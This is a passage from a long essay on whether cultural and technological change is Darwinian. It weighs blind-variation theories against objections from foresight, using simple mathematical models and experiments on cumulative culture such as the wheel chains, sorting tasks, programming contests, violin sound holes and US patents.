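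Good evidence supports parts of Edelman's theory. In newborn mammals several nerve fibres reach each muscle fibre, and all but one later withdraw. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich and colleagues cut a nerve from the hand in adult monkeys and found that the brain area that had responded to that nerve came to respond to other parts of the hand. Connections evidently compete, but ordinary theories of learning, in which connections strengthen with use, predict much the same results, so these experiments don't favour Edelman's theory over them.

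Francis Crick objected in a 1989 review, "Neural Edelmanism", that Edelman's theory had no worthwhile analogy with natural selection. When an antibody fits, the cells that make it multiply. When a group of neurons does well, its connections get stronger, but it has no offspring to inherit them. This is a serious gap by Lewontin's conditions. Pruning connections is closer to the sorting in Buskes's solar system example, and strengthening the surviving ones is closer to what happens in Frank's example of a single network.

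Campbell's theory requires only that something preserve the selected variants, so it can survive Crick's objection. A single circuit could change itself at random, keep the changes that help and reverse the rest, and so build up improvements without copying anything. Copying would still be an advantage, because the brain could keep a good solution intact while testing many variations at once on copies of it.

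Chrisantha Fernando, K. K. Karishma and Eörs Szathmáry suggested how one circuit of neurons might copy its wiring to another in "Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology" (2008). Their model relies on a known learning rule, in which a connection between two neurons gets stronger if the first regularly fires just before the second. Suppose each neuron in circuit A has a partner in circuit B. If neuron A1 is connected to A2, stimulating A1 makes A2 fire a moment later. Their partners, B1 and B2, fire in the same order, so the connection from B1 to B2 strengthens. As this happens across the circuit, B acquires the same wiring as A. If A2 then sets off A3, B may also acquire a false shortcut from B1 to B3. The model therefore adds neurons that compare the two circuits and correct such mistakes, and the mistakes they miss provide variation.

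A 2016 paper by Szathmáry and other colleagues, "Breeding Novel Solutions in the Brain", proposes that networks copy patterns of activity rather than wiring. Each network recalls a pattern, sometimes imperfectly, and the best results go to other networks, which store them and produce new variations. This requires less precise anatomy than copying wiring does. Both papers rely on computer simulations, not recordings of such copying and selection in a living brain. They show that neurons could run a full Darwinian process, which answers Crick's objection in principle, but leave open whether brains do.

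Brain imaging supports a looser version of the theory. Simonton cites work by Jung and colleagues (2015) that links the quality of people's ideas to the number they produce. This link fits trying many ideas and keeping a few, but it would also fit a brain that generates mostly sensible ideas and never copies any of them.

### Whether the reply could be wrong

Defenders of the reply have an answer for almost any example of foresight. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, grants that people facing a practical problem have some idea of what will work, but says they got it from earlier trial and error. It goes on to "postulate" that every case of non-blindness can be explained this way. Stein and Lipton defend a related view. They compare the rules of thumb that guide scientists to existing biological features that happen to make new ones easier to evolve,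 as feathers that kept animals warm did for wings.

Kronfeldner draws a distinction that weakens this comparison. The results of past selection, such as feathers, can limit which changes are possible now, but they don't make a change more likely because it would be useful. Knowledge can have that effect on ideas. Her example is the chemist August Kekulé, who worked out that the benzene molecule forms a ring. What he knew about benzene helped him think of the ring, and he then used the same knowledge to judge it. The standard the idea had to meet had therefore helped to produce it, which doesn't happen with mutations, however much evolution lies behind them.

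Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", which would cover any idea the thinker can't be sure will succeed. Kronfeldner observes that this moves the boundary from one extreme to the other. In biology, variation stops being blind as soon as usefulness has any influence on what arises, whereas in Campbell's later sense it stops only when success is guaranteed. Nearly every human idea falls between these extremes, so critics can call it directed and Campbell can call it blind while agreeing on the facts.

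The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program written to prove theorems, kept any step that made a formula look more like the target formula. Campbell granted that this rule saved much searching but said it missed proofs that required first moving away from the target. Bruce Neilson, quoted in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, reads Campbell as counting such a program as blind because its rules might be wrong, even though it follows them mechanically. The essay disputes parts of Neilson's reading, so even sympathetic readers of Campbell disagree about what he meant by "blind".

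In *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of *Without Miracles*, Cziko admits that the theory may be true by definition when its supporters say that new knowledge must "of necessity" come from blind trials. But he thinks Campbell's claim about all gains in knowledge can also take a form that evidence could refute. In that form, it rules out any process by which the world directly imposes its structure on an organism or a mind. Pauling's theory of antibodies described such a process and could have been correct. This is the best answer to the charge that selection theory is empty, but it only counters views like Pauling's, and hardly anyone who believes in intelligent design by engineers holds such a view of how engineers think.

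Simonton answers that his definitions, unlike "bachelors are unmarried men", have a consequence that isn't obvious. When he generated 10,000 imaginary ideas and plotted their creativity against their sightedness, the points formed a rough triangle. Ideas at the sighted end were uniformly low in creativity, while those at the blind end ranged from worthless to brilliant. But he calculated both quantities from the same three numbers, so the triangle follows from his formulas and would appear whatever real thinkers were like.

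Simonton does better with predictions about behaviour. If creators can't tell which ideas will work, they should produce many that don't, and should sometimes return to one they had put aside. Simonton says that if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first attempt, the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity. That is a real test, but not a very risky one, because few critics believe inventors usually succeed first time. Kronfeldner calls the whole debate "much ado about almost nothing" for this reason. Riskier predictions haven't lasted. Simonton once held that a creator's proportion of successes should stay the same however many attempts they make, but after several studies challenged this, he decided it had never followed from Campbell's theory.

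The Price equation can make the reply more specific. In the earlier example, designers who improved every copy of a device by 0.5 contributed 0.5 through transmission. On the Darwinian view, this 0.5 includes the effect of selection among the designers' ideas, which can be checked by looking at the ideas they rejected. Suppose a designer thinks of three changes, which would alter performance by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and uses the best. The average effect of the three is 0, so choosing among them accounts for the whole gain. If the changes had effects of +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5 instead, the average would be 0.4, and choosing would account for only 0.1. The device improves equally in both cases, but in the second the designer owes most of the improvement to having good ideas to begin with, rather than to trial and selection.

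## The case that foresight makes change less Darwinian

The most common objection to Darwinian accounts of culture is that people improve things on purpose. In *Foresight in cultural evolution*, Mesoudi (2007) quotes an anthropologist, a historian, a sociologist and a psychologist who make it. The psychologist, Nick Chater, accepts Dawkins's description of natural selection as a blind watchmaker but says that "sighted watchmakers" shape culture. Many universal Darwinists already allow variation to be directed, so critics need to show that inventors' intentions explain so much that selection has little left to explain.

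### Mutations with an author

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker tried to show this in *How the Mind Works* (1997) by imagining complex ideas arising the way eyes did. People would occasionally mishear a sentence as they passed it on, as some of the crowd in *Life of Brian* hear "Blessed are the cheesemakers" instead of "Blessed are the peacemakers". If the new version was easier to remember, it would take over. After enough of these errors, the sentence might turn into Neil Armstrong's remark about one small step for a man. Pinker thinks it is obvious that nobody comes up with a memorable sentence this way, let alone a symphony, and that somebody has to work at it.

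Defenders of cultural evolution often reply that it is Lamarckian, after the French biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, meaning that cultural variation is directed and that people pass on improvements they acquired during their lives. Pinker thinks this reply concedes the argument. If inventors direct the "mutations", then what happens in their minds explains why the results are ingenious, and a theory that takes directed variation for granted leaves that ingenuity unexplained. He accepts that models of transmission can explain which ideas become popular, but he compares them to epidemiology, not to Darwin's explanation of design.

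The best Darwinian reply, apart from Campbell's claim that invention is itself selection among ideas, is that Pinker's examples each have a single author. Mesoudi's 2011 book *Cultural Evolution* describes how the Sumerians began writing number symbols in about 2400 BC, how the Babylonians later made a digit's value depend on its place, and how Hindu and Mayan mathematicians each added a written zero. Each step was presumably an intelligent answer to a problem, but nobody in Sumer was working towards algebra. Like Buskes's point about accumulation, this limits Pinker's argument but gives little support to the idea that selection was at work.

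Kronfeldner makes the objection more precise with an idea from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Variation and selection are coupled if the factors that produce a variant overlap with those that determine whether it survives. They were coupled in Kekulé's work on benzene, but they are uncoupled in biology. Coupling comes in degrees. Suppose one in a hundred possible changes to a pump would improve it. If engineers propose changes at random, they need log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information from testing to find a good one (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options). If they understand pumps well enough that half their proposals are good, they need only one bit from testing, because their knowledge has supplied the other 5.6.

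In this example, selection contributes little to the design, but a company that stopped testing would still sell a bad pump half the time. Kronfeldner doesn't conclude that coupling abolishes selection either. In "Is Cultural Evolution Lamarckian?" (2007), she argues that a population can remain Darwinian even if its variation is directed and its members pass on what they have acquired. It stops being Darwinian if it changes only because its members all change in the same way.

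### Foresight without clairvoyance

Mesoudi's main reply to the objection from intention is that inventors' foresight is fallible. Thomas Edison, for example, expected people to use his 1877 phonograph for office dictation and opposed its use for music. If inventors were clairvoyant, they would make only the design that was going to succeed, and there would be no alternatives to select from.

This is true, but few critics believe that inventors can foresee the future perfectly, as Mesoudi acknowledges. He says the critics start from the claim that people have some foresight and draw a conclusion that would follow only if their foresight were perfect. That is a fair criticism of anyone who says that foresight makes Darwinian theory inapplicable, but it doesn't apply to the more modest claim that selection explains less as foresight improves.

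Mesoudi also argues that biology has a kind of foresight of its own. The classic evidence that mutation is blind comes from an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, exposed each to a virus, and found that the number of resistant bacteria varied widely between cultures. If the virus had caused the mutations for resistance, the numbers should have been similar. Wide variation is what would be expected if the mutations had happened earlier by chance, because a bacterium that mutated ten divisions before the virus arrived would have about a thousand resistant descendants by then, while one that had only just mutated would have hardly any.

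Later experiments complicated this by showing that starving *E. coli* bacteria activate an enzyme that raises their mutation rate, so they produce more mutations just when a new way of feeding would be most useful. But they also produce more useless and harmful ones. If one mutation in a million helps, doubling the number of mutations doubles the number of helpful ones, but the proportion is still one in a million. The variation is as blind as before in the sense that matters here, and Mesoudi accepts that the mutations aren't directed at a particular solution.

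Animal learning is a better example. Honeybees learn to recognise flowers by smell first, then colour, then shape, which is the order of these cues from most to least reliable, so bees are born with a bias towards learning something useful. A bee's learning is therefore directed, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, whereas an engineer's improvement is kept in the drawings for the next model.

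The strongest version of the objection that Mesoudi considers is based on mental time travel, psychologists' term for the ability to imagine future events, including ones unlike anything that has happened before. He concedes that natural selection has no counterpart, since it can prepare organisms only for conditions resembling past ones. He replies that imagining the future accurately is very hard. For example, a shopkeeper planning a price cut has to imagine how rivals will respond, how she will respond to them, and what everyone will want by then.

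He adds that evolutionary methods work on culture, which would be surprising if foresight had made culture non-Darwinian. But a family tree of languages or tools, like Basalla's continuity between artefacts, is evidence of descent, not selection. *Foresight in cultural evolution* is more cautious about its historical evidence. It warns that scholars on either side can pick the inventions that suit them, and it calls for a systematic sample.

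### Power and history

Lewontin was one of the harshest critics of applying his own principles to culture. In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that a collection of things can change because each member goes through a similar series of changes as it ages, as stars do, or because some variants leave more offspring than others, as happens in species. Only the second process is Darwinian, and they denied that cultural change generally works this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found nothing in culture that corresponds to biological reproduction or natural selection, and they thought evolutionary schemes leave out the power relations and particular histories that explain most cultural change.

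Suppose a government makes every school teach in the national language and punishes children for speaking a minority language. Two generations later, nearly everyone speaks the national language. A Darwinian can say that the national language had higher cultural fitness, or that the government practised artificial selection. Neither description is wrong, but an explanation of why the minority language disappeared has to include the government's policy and why parents couldn't resist it.

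The sociologist W. G. Runciman answered in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that general theory and particular history are compatible, as they are in the study of species, where biologists also need local facts. In the 1970s, average beak size in a population of Galápagos finches rose after a drought because birds with large beaks could open more kinds of seed. Darwin's theory does not predict droughts, but biologists still find it useful.

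Runciman is right about compatibility, but biologists could measure the finches' beaks and count the survivors, while social science journals, as Nettle (2017) observes in *Hanging On To The Edges*, are not full of calculations of cultural fitness. Cultural Darwinism may just need more time, since plate tectonics took about 60 years to go from derision to universal acceptance. There may also be a simpler reason why such calculations are uncommon. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1991 that social scientists mostly want to know why people adopt one idea and not another, and that once they know this, they learn little from a model that adds up the adoptions.

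The best answer to Sober is a case where adding up gives a result that few people would guess. Italian women went from having about five children each to about two, and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman asked how a preference for small families could have spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their finding that it couldn't have spread if women adopted whichever preference was most common around them, so women must have been willing to adopt it while it was still rare. Choosing to have two children is about as deliberate as a choice can be, and the model was still informative. But it is a model of learning, and would be just as useful to someone who rejected universal Darwinism.

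### Nelson's broad church

Richard Nelson, who developed the evolutionary theory of firms' routines with Sidney Winter, accepts much of the critics' case but denies that it counts against evolution. In *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, Nelson (2005) points out that social scientists had evolutionary theories before Darwin. Mandeville, for example, described the warship of his day as the product of many small changes made over the years without an overall plan. Nelson welcomes the clearer mechanism Darwin supplied but sees no reason to expect the details of social evolution to match those of biology.

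He thinks they differ a good deal. Engineers compare designs through calculation, simulation, wind-tunnel tests and prototypes before anyone buys an aircraft, so many of the variants never reach the market. No sharp line separates the variants people only contemplate from those they put into practice. Survival is often not at stake either. A scientist can change her mind, and a firm that is losing to its rivals can adopt their methods instead of going bankrupt, so a practice can spread through a whole industry without any firm closing. Some practices belong to groups, since nobody can play football or run a steelworks alone.

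People also hold their practices more loosely than organisms hold their genes. An animal either has a particular gene or doesn't, whereas a scientist may half understand a theory and half believe it. In a related example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from a model by Pontus Strimling and colleagues, home cooks learn many recipes over the years but make only a few regularly. What people eat therefore depends on which recipes they keep making as well as which they pass on.

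Nelson still calls the process evolutionary because competent engineers bet on different designs, and later competition largely determines who was right. In that limited sense, he thinks Campbell was correct to call new ventures partly blind. How blind they are depends on how much people can find out before they commit. A laboratory can test a new alloy cheaply, but managers usually have to reorganise the company to find out whether a reorganisation works.

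Nelson thinks the main task is to identify the criteria people use to select and who enforces them. Members of a profession may agree that a treatment should work but still have to judge it by something easier to observe. In 2005 he gave the example of routine mammography for all women. Doctors were still disputing its benefits after years of use. Some sociologists say that selection in science and technology is decided by who has the power to impose their interests. Nelson thinks this goes too far, because theories that keep failing tests tend to drop out of the textbooks, and many technologies have improved dramatically by standards almost everyone accepts.

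Hodgson and Knudsen could agree with nearly all of this, since they don't require cultural replicators to behave like genes. Nelson's remaining disagreement with them is about vocabulary. He worries that the terms "replicator" and "interactor" lead people to look for things resembling genes and bodies when they should examine the criteria of selection. His own version is even more flexible than theirs, which makes it easier to criticize as empty.

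### Guided variation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), found a way to separate what learning contributes from what selection contributes. Suppose that each young farmer copies the planting depth of an older farmer picked at random, then experiments and moves some of the way towards the depth that seems best. Let *x* be the average depth in one generation, *H* the depth that seems best, and *a* the fraction of the distance that learners cover. A farmer who starts at *x* moves by *a*(*H* − *x*), so the next generation's average is

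x′ = x + a(H − x) = (1 − a)x + aH

Boyd and Richerson call this guided variation. If *x* starts at 0 centimetres, *H* is 10 and *a* is 0.2, the average rises to 2 in the first generation, then to 3.6 and 4.88. The remaining distance shrinks by a fifth each generation, so after ten generations the average is about 8.9. There was no selection, because every older farmer was equally likely to be copied, yet the population still became well adapted. In the Price equation, the covariance is zero and the transmission term accounts for all of the change.

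Guided variation also works when selection can't. If every farmer starts at exactly 0, selection has no differences to act on, yet the farmers improve faster than at any later time because they have the furthest to go. This shows that foresight, or even ordinary learning, can replace selection as a source of adaptation.

A Darwinian can reply that the equation doesn't explain *H*. Learners judge what is best partly by inherited tests such as taste, which can mislead them, as it does with saccharin. A more dangerous case is manioc, a starchy root that can release hydrogen cyanide unless it is properly processed. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the bitter taste goes away before the root is safe, and symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal. Someone who learned by tasting would stop processing the root too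 early and wouldn't notice the mistake. Henrich therefore attributes the traditional processing method to gradual cultural adaptation across a population rather than to one person's insight.

Adding selection to the equation shows what is at stake. Say the bitterness goes after two days of processing, so *H* is 2. Healthier families process their manioc for longer and more people copy them, which adds half a day to the average each generation before the learners make their own adjustments. Then

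x′ = (1 − a)(x + 0.5) + 2a

which settles at 2 + 0.5(1 − *a*)/*a* days. If *a* is 0.2, people end up processing manioc for four days. If they trust their own tongues more and *a* is 0.5, they end up at two and a half. So directed variation can undo what selection has achieved when learners aim at the wrong target. The constant half-day is a simplification, since selection would weaken as the food became safer. And the reply has a limit, because once chemists can measure cyanide they can set *H* correctly, and learners will then reach a safe method without any selection among families.

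### Copies that drift towards a typical form

Changes in transmission don't have to aim at anything useful. Sperber's theory of cultural attraction starts from his observation that people tend to reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. Someone who enjoys a slice of Victoria sponge and goes home to bake one probably uses a recipe she already knew instead of working it out from the slice. The two cakes are alike because both bakers know the standard recipe.

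Sperber uses the term "attractor" for a form that such reconstructions tend towards, whether or not people find it appealing. If an engineering problem has only a few good solutions and they are easy to find, people will keep arriving at them even if nobody copies anyone else. Shared emotions, memory and local customs can have the same effect.

A small example shows how this differs from selection. Everyone in a village knows a story with an odd ending, and each of them tells it once to one listener. Listeners sometimes remember the odd ending as the usual one, and less often make the opposite mistake:

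| Version told | Chance the listener remembers the usual ending | Chance the listener remembers the odd ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual ending | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Odd ending | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If *p* is the share of people with the usual ending, the next share is 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.6*p*. Starting from zero, the share rises to 30%, 48% and 59%, and eventually levels off at 75%. No version is told more often than another, so selection plays no part. The equation is guided variation again, with *a* equal to 0.4 and *H* equal to 0.75, except that the target is now whatever people find easiest to remember. If people copied perfectly and told the usual version twice as often, selection alone would never make it appear in a village where nobody knew it.

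Baboons produced a similar result in a 2014 experiment by Nicolas Claidière and colleagues. Each baboon briefly saw a grid of 16 squares with four lit up, then had to touch those four. Its answer, right or wrong, became the pattern for the next baboon. Over 12 rounds, the scattered squares turned into compact shapes that were easier to remember. Each pattern had exactly one successor, and no baboon was trying to improve the patterns.

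In "How Darwinian Is Cultural Evolution?", also from 2014, Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips and Sperber sort explanations of culture into four frameworks, each a special case of the one before. A populational explanation treats culture as a collection of items whose frequencies change. An evolutionary explanation derives the frequencies at one time from the frequencies just before. A selectional explanation adds that some types spread because they do better than others, and a replicative explanation adds that they spread by making faithful copies of themselves. The village story is populational and evolutionary but not selectional. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber think such cases are common, and they treat selection as one form of attraction.

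Henrich and Boyd offered two replies in a 2002 paper. The first is that a population can preserve a tradition even if individuals copy it badly. Suppose 90% of people hold one belief, the rest hold another, and learners misread what any given person believes a fifth of the time. If each learner copies one person, the more common belief's share falls to 74% in a generation and then drifts towards half. If each learner consults five people and adopts the majority view, the share falls only to 89% in a generation and then levels off at about 85%. Conformity can therefore provide the reliable inheritance that selection needs, although Lewens doubts that the evidence for conformity is as strong as its supporters think.

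Their other reply is that attraction can support a Darwinian account. If retellings drift towards either a happy ending or a tragic one, listeners will reliably reproduce the type of ending even though they remember few of the words. Selection can then act between the two endings. This works well when there are several strong attractors, but if there is only one, all versions converge on it and leave no variation for selection to act on.

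### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) turns the whole dispute into a question of degree. He keeps Lewontin's conditions as a minimum and then asks how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection. He places each population in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include these five:

- Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
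- Abundance of variation is how much the members of the population differ.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape is whether small changes make small differences to success. If nearly every small change is disastrous, a population can't improve step by step.
- Dependence on intrinsic traits is how far success reflects what the members are like, as opposed to luck or location. Being struck by lightning has little to do with an animal's qualities.
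- Competition is how far one member's success comes at the others' expense. Lewontin's bacteria with broth to spare are further from the clearest cases than bacteria that are running out.

The following placements are rough, and a specialist could argue with several of them.

| | Bacteria facing an antibiotic | Songs learned by ear | Airliner designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity of heredity | High | Moderate | High within a model, lower between models |
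| Abundance of variation | High | Moderate | Low |
| Smoothness | Fairly high | High | Low |
| Dependence on intrinsic traits | High | Mixed, since a singer's prestige matters | Mixed, since subsidies and existing fleets matter |
| Competition | High | Moderate | High |

The bacteria are close to what Godfrey-Smith calls a paradigm case, and the songs are further from it. Airliners compete as fiercely as organisms do, but there are very few of them, and a small change to one part can make the aircraft unsafe. Designers deal with this by changing several parts at once and calculating the result. Blind variation would rarely produce a set of changes that worked together.

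None of the five dimensions measures foresight directly, but it shows up mainly as a loss of heredity. In the guided variation equation, a farmer whose teacher planted one centimetre deeper than average plants only 1 − *a* centimetres deeper than average. If *a* is 0.2, the farmer keeps 80% of the difference. If *a* is 1, everyone works out the best depth independently and the teacher's depth has no effect.

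Godfrey-Smith makes much the same point by comparing rules people might use to choose how to behave. If each villager plants whatever the most successful neighbour planted last year, each field has a parent in the field it was copied from, and better crops leave more descendants. If each villager instead works out the best crop from prices and rainfall, the fields have no parents because nobody is copying. The same crop might take over in both villages, but only the first is a Darwinian population to any great extent.

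A Darwinian can accept all this and still object that a low position doesn't show that selection contributes little. The scheme has no agreed scales and no rule for combining them, so it can't measure how much selection contributes. Airliners may be a marginal Darwinian population, but if two manufacturers offer different designs and the airlines buy only one, selection has determined which design people will fly in.

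### Dennett on comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett used Godfrey-Smith's diagrams to illustrate his view that human culture began as a thoroughly Darwinian process and became less so, or "de-Darwinized", as people came to understand what they were doing. Words and habits first spread much as viruses do. The people who picked them up had no theory of why these words and habits were useful and might not even have noticed them. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, and he sees it throughout nature, for example in termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one.

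Boatbuilding is a human example. Dennett quotes the French philosopher Alain, who wrote in 1908 that fishermen copy boats from other boats, and that badly made ones sink before anyone can copy them. Alain concluded that the sea shapes the boats. The builders needed skill, but not an understanding of hydrodynamics. A modern naval architect has that understanding and can reject a bad hull before anyone sails in it.

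On Dennett's account, comprehension came gradually. People began to notice their own habits and words, then to criticise and improve them, and eventually to design things from the top down for reasons they could state. Search became more directed as this happened. But Dennett doesn't think anyone has reached the extreme where a designer finds answers without searching for them, and he doesn't believe Picasso's boast that he worked this way.

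This is a large concession from one of universal Darwinism's best-known defenders. Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay had already argued in a short commentary, *A continuum of mindfulness* (2006), that both cultural and biological evolution range from the mindless to the mindful. They also warned against assuming that successful cultural traits help people have children, or even that people will think those traits worth having.

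The claim about the distant past is hard to test, since the first words left no record. Darwinians can answer the claim about the present better, by pointing out that comprehension is patchy. A naval architect understands hulls but not necessarily shipping markets, and people who speak carefully still change their language in ways that nobody planned. Dennett also expects part of the trend to reverse in a coming age of "post-intelligent design", in which engineers use evolutionary algorithms and machine learning to produce things that work although nobody fully understands how.

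## How blind invention is in practice

Experimenters can't question the first boatbuilders about what they understood, but they can give people an unfamiliar device, watch them improve it and then test whether they know why it got better.

### Wheels and bows

Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2019 with a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that slides to any of 12 positions. Its speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where they put the wheel's centre of mass. Students in Lille worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

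The wheels of the first students in the chains averaged 124 metres per hour on their last attempt. The fifth students' wheels averaged 146, and the fastest possible speed was about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so the students' understanding apparently hadn't improved along with the wheels.

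In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next student, but the wheels improved no faster. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both of the factors that matter. Students whose theory covered only one factor mostly tried settings that fitted the theory, and they understood the other factor worse than students who had inherited no theory.

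However, the students weren't guessing blindly. Derex and colleagues noticed that the students tended to put the centre of mass in places that give the wheel a good start, which suggests they had useful intuitions about how wheels behave. The experiment involved no selection among students, since each had one successor. In the Price equation, all of the improvement would count as transmission. Any sorting of designs happened while each student compared speeds and decided what to try next.

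François Osiurak and colleagues suspected that the test had missed an improvement in understanding. Its third answer option, "no difference", was never correct. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points. For *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the researchers built a copy of the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and added a control group that never saw the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

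Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 participants in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the knowledge test had no relation to wheel speed, but the theories that participants wrote improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare finished ones. That seems right, but the link between theories and speed doesn't show that the theories made the wheels faster, because someone who has just seen a fast wheel has more to write about.

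All three experiments fit the view that a partial and often mistaken understanding is enough when feedback is quick and exact. Participants learned within about half a minute how well each setting worked, and few inventors get feedback that quick and exact. Högberg and colleagues also warn that students who know some physics and move the weights through a computer are a poor model for people whose survival depended on their tools.

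Jacob Harris, Brian Wood and Robert Boyd, who was also one of Derex's co-authors, studied people who do depend on their tools. The Hadza of northern Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether a bow that is harder to draw shoots a faster arrow, and the researchers compared the answers with engineering evidence. The bow makers understood some trade-offs in bow design but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and some design choices seemed to follow custom.

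So people can keep making an excellent bow without fully understanding it. But we can't tell from the interviews whether the people who introduced each feature understood it at the time, because once everyone makes bows that way, nobody needs to remember the reason.

### Choosing whom to copy

Participants in the wheel experiments mostly could not choose whom to learn from. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people can. Its 3,450 participants had to sort six images into a hidden order. Comparing two images swapped them if they were in the wrong order, and participants earned more if they sorted all six with fewer comparisons.

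The first generation worked alone. For the next 11 generations, learners in ten populations could see how well members of the previous generation had scored before choosing up to three to learn from. In ten matched populations, which started from the same first generations, learners could not see the scores.

Two methods became common. Selection sort compares the first position with every later one, then does the same for the second, and so on. It always works and always takes 15 comparisons. Gnome sort compares neighbours and follows an image back along the row until it no longer needs to be swapped. It can take as few as five comparisons, but the user has to remember where each sweep began. Only 20 of the 150 people in the first generation used gnome sort, but by the last few generations it dominated eight of the ten populations with visible scores. Selection sort dominated nine of the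 ten without visible scores.

Gnome sort is hard to pass on. Only about 35% of the people who learned from a high scorer became high scorers themselves. By the earlier rule for recipes, a method with that success rate needs nearly three times as many learners as its rivals to spread. This estimate is rough, because people could watch several demonstrators and sometimes found the method on their own. Visible scores brought in the extra learners. Without visible scores, the populations settled on the method that was easiest to learn, much as Sperber would expect.

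Thompson and colleagues also had people work alone for 52 rounds, as much practice as four generations had combined. They did better than the populations with invisible scores but worse than those with visible ones, so selection evidently added something that practice didn't. This doesn't make the variation blind, because gnome sort came from people trying to solve the puzzle efficiently. The experiment shows that selection can determine which of several intelligent ideas survives, at least when everyone can see an accurate score.

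Programming contests are closer to real engineering. The software company MathWorks ran 19 of them between 1998 and 2012. Each lasted about a week and was based on a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time. Once an entry had a score, anyone could copy its code. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed all 47,967 entries. The best entry in a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first.

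Miu and colleagues distinguished "tweaks", which changed the leading entry slightly, from "leaps", which had little in common with it. There were two or three tweaks for every leap among all entries, but 16 for every leap among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. Leaps often failed badly, but a successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much as a successful tweak. On those averages, leaps account for about 40% of the total improvement, although the size of the gains varied enormously.

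Only about 6% of entries took the lead, even though the contestants knew what they were doing. Changing characters at random would break nearly any program, so their knowledge had already raised the success rate from almost nothing to 6%. The high failure rate therefore isn't evidence of blind variation. By the measure in the pump example, testing still had to supply about four bits of information for each advance.

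In a follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found that most progress came from contestants who moved flexibly between copying and innovating, while habitual copiers and pure innovators contributed less.

### Violins, patents and wings

Historical records cover longer periods than experiments, but they usually leave out the failures. *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (Nia, Jain and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how the shape of a violin's sound holes affects the power of its low notes. Most of the air flows near the edge of a hole, so a long, thin hole works better than a round one of the same area. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the holes in violins and their ancestors changed from circles to slender f-shapes, which roughly doubled the efficiency.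 In the workshops of the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families, f-holes grew about 30% longer over two centuries, and power rose by about 60%.

Nicholas Makris, one of the researchers, thinks small copying errors could have supplied the variation. In MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*, he says the makers definitely knew which instruments were better to copy, but he can't say whether they understood that slender holes made those instruments better. If he is right, violin makers chose among accidental variants, as pigeon breeders do.

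The slow pace of change is weak evidence that violin makers worked blindly. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, which describes a study of 470 violins, treats gradual change as a sign that nobody had the final design in mind. But the sound holes grew by 30% in two centuries, which is only about 3% every 25 years. A craftsman's slips could produce changes that small, and so could a cautious maker who lengthened the holes a little because the last slightly longer pair had sounded good. Accidental errors should make holes too short about as often as too long, whereas deliberate changes should mostly go one way. Testing this would require the rejected instruments too, many of which are probably lost.

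*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied a much larger record, US patents from 1790 to 2010. Examiners label the new features of each invention with codes from a list that now has about 161,000 entries, and 77% of the patents have at least two codes. Few new codes appeared after about 1870, but inventors kept finding new combinations of old ones. Throughout the period, about 60% of new patents had a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing one.

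The reused combinations show that inventors don't choose technologies at random. The codes allow about 13 billion pairs, so random combinations would hardly ever repeat. Even if every patent with a single code is a reuse, at least 17% of patents repeat a combination of two or more codes. But this repetition doesn't require foresight, because someone who blindly changes an existing pump will usually end up with another pump.

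Youn and colleagues note that nobody would bother to patent a useless combination such as an espresso-making toothbrush. A patent has to be for something new, useful and not obvious, so patent records can't show what share of inventors' ideas fail. That share matters most for judging how blind invention is.

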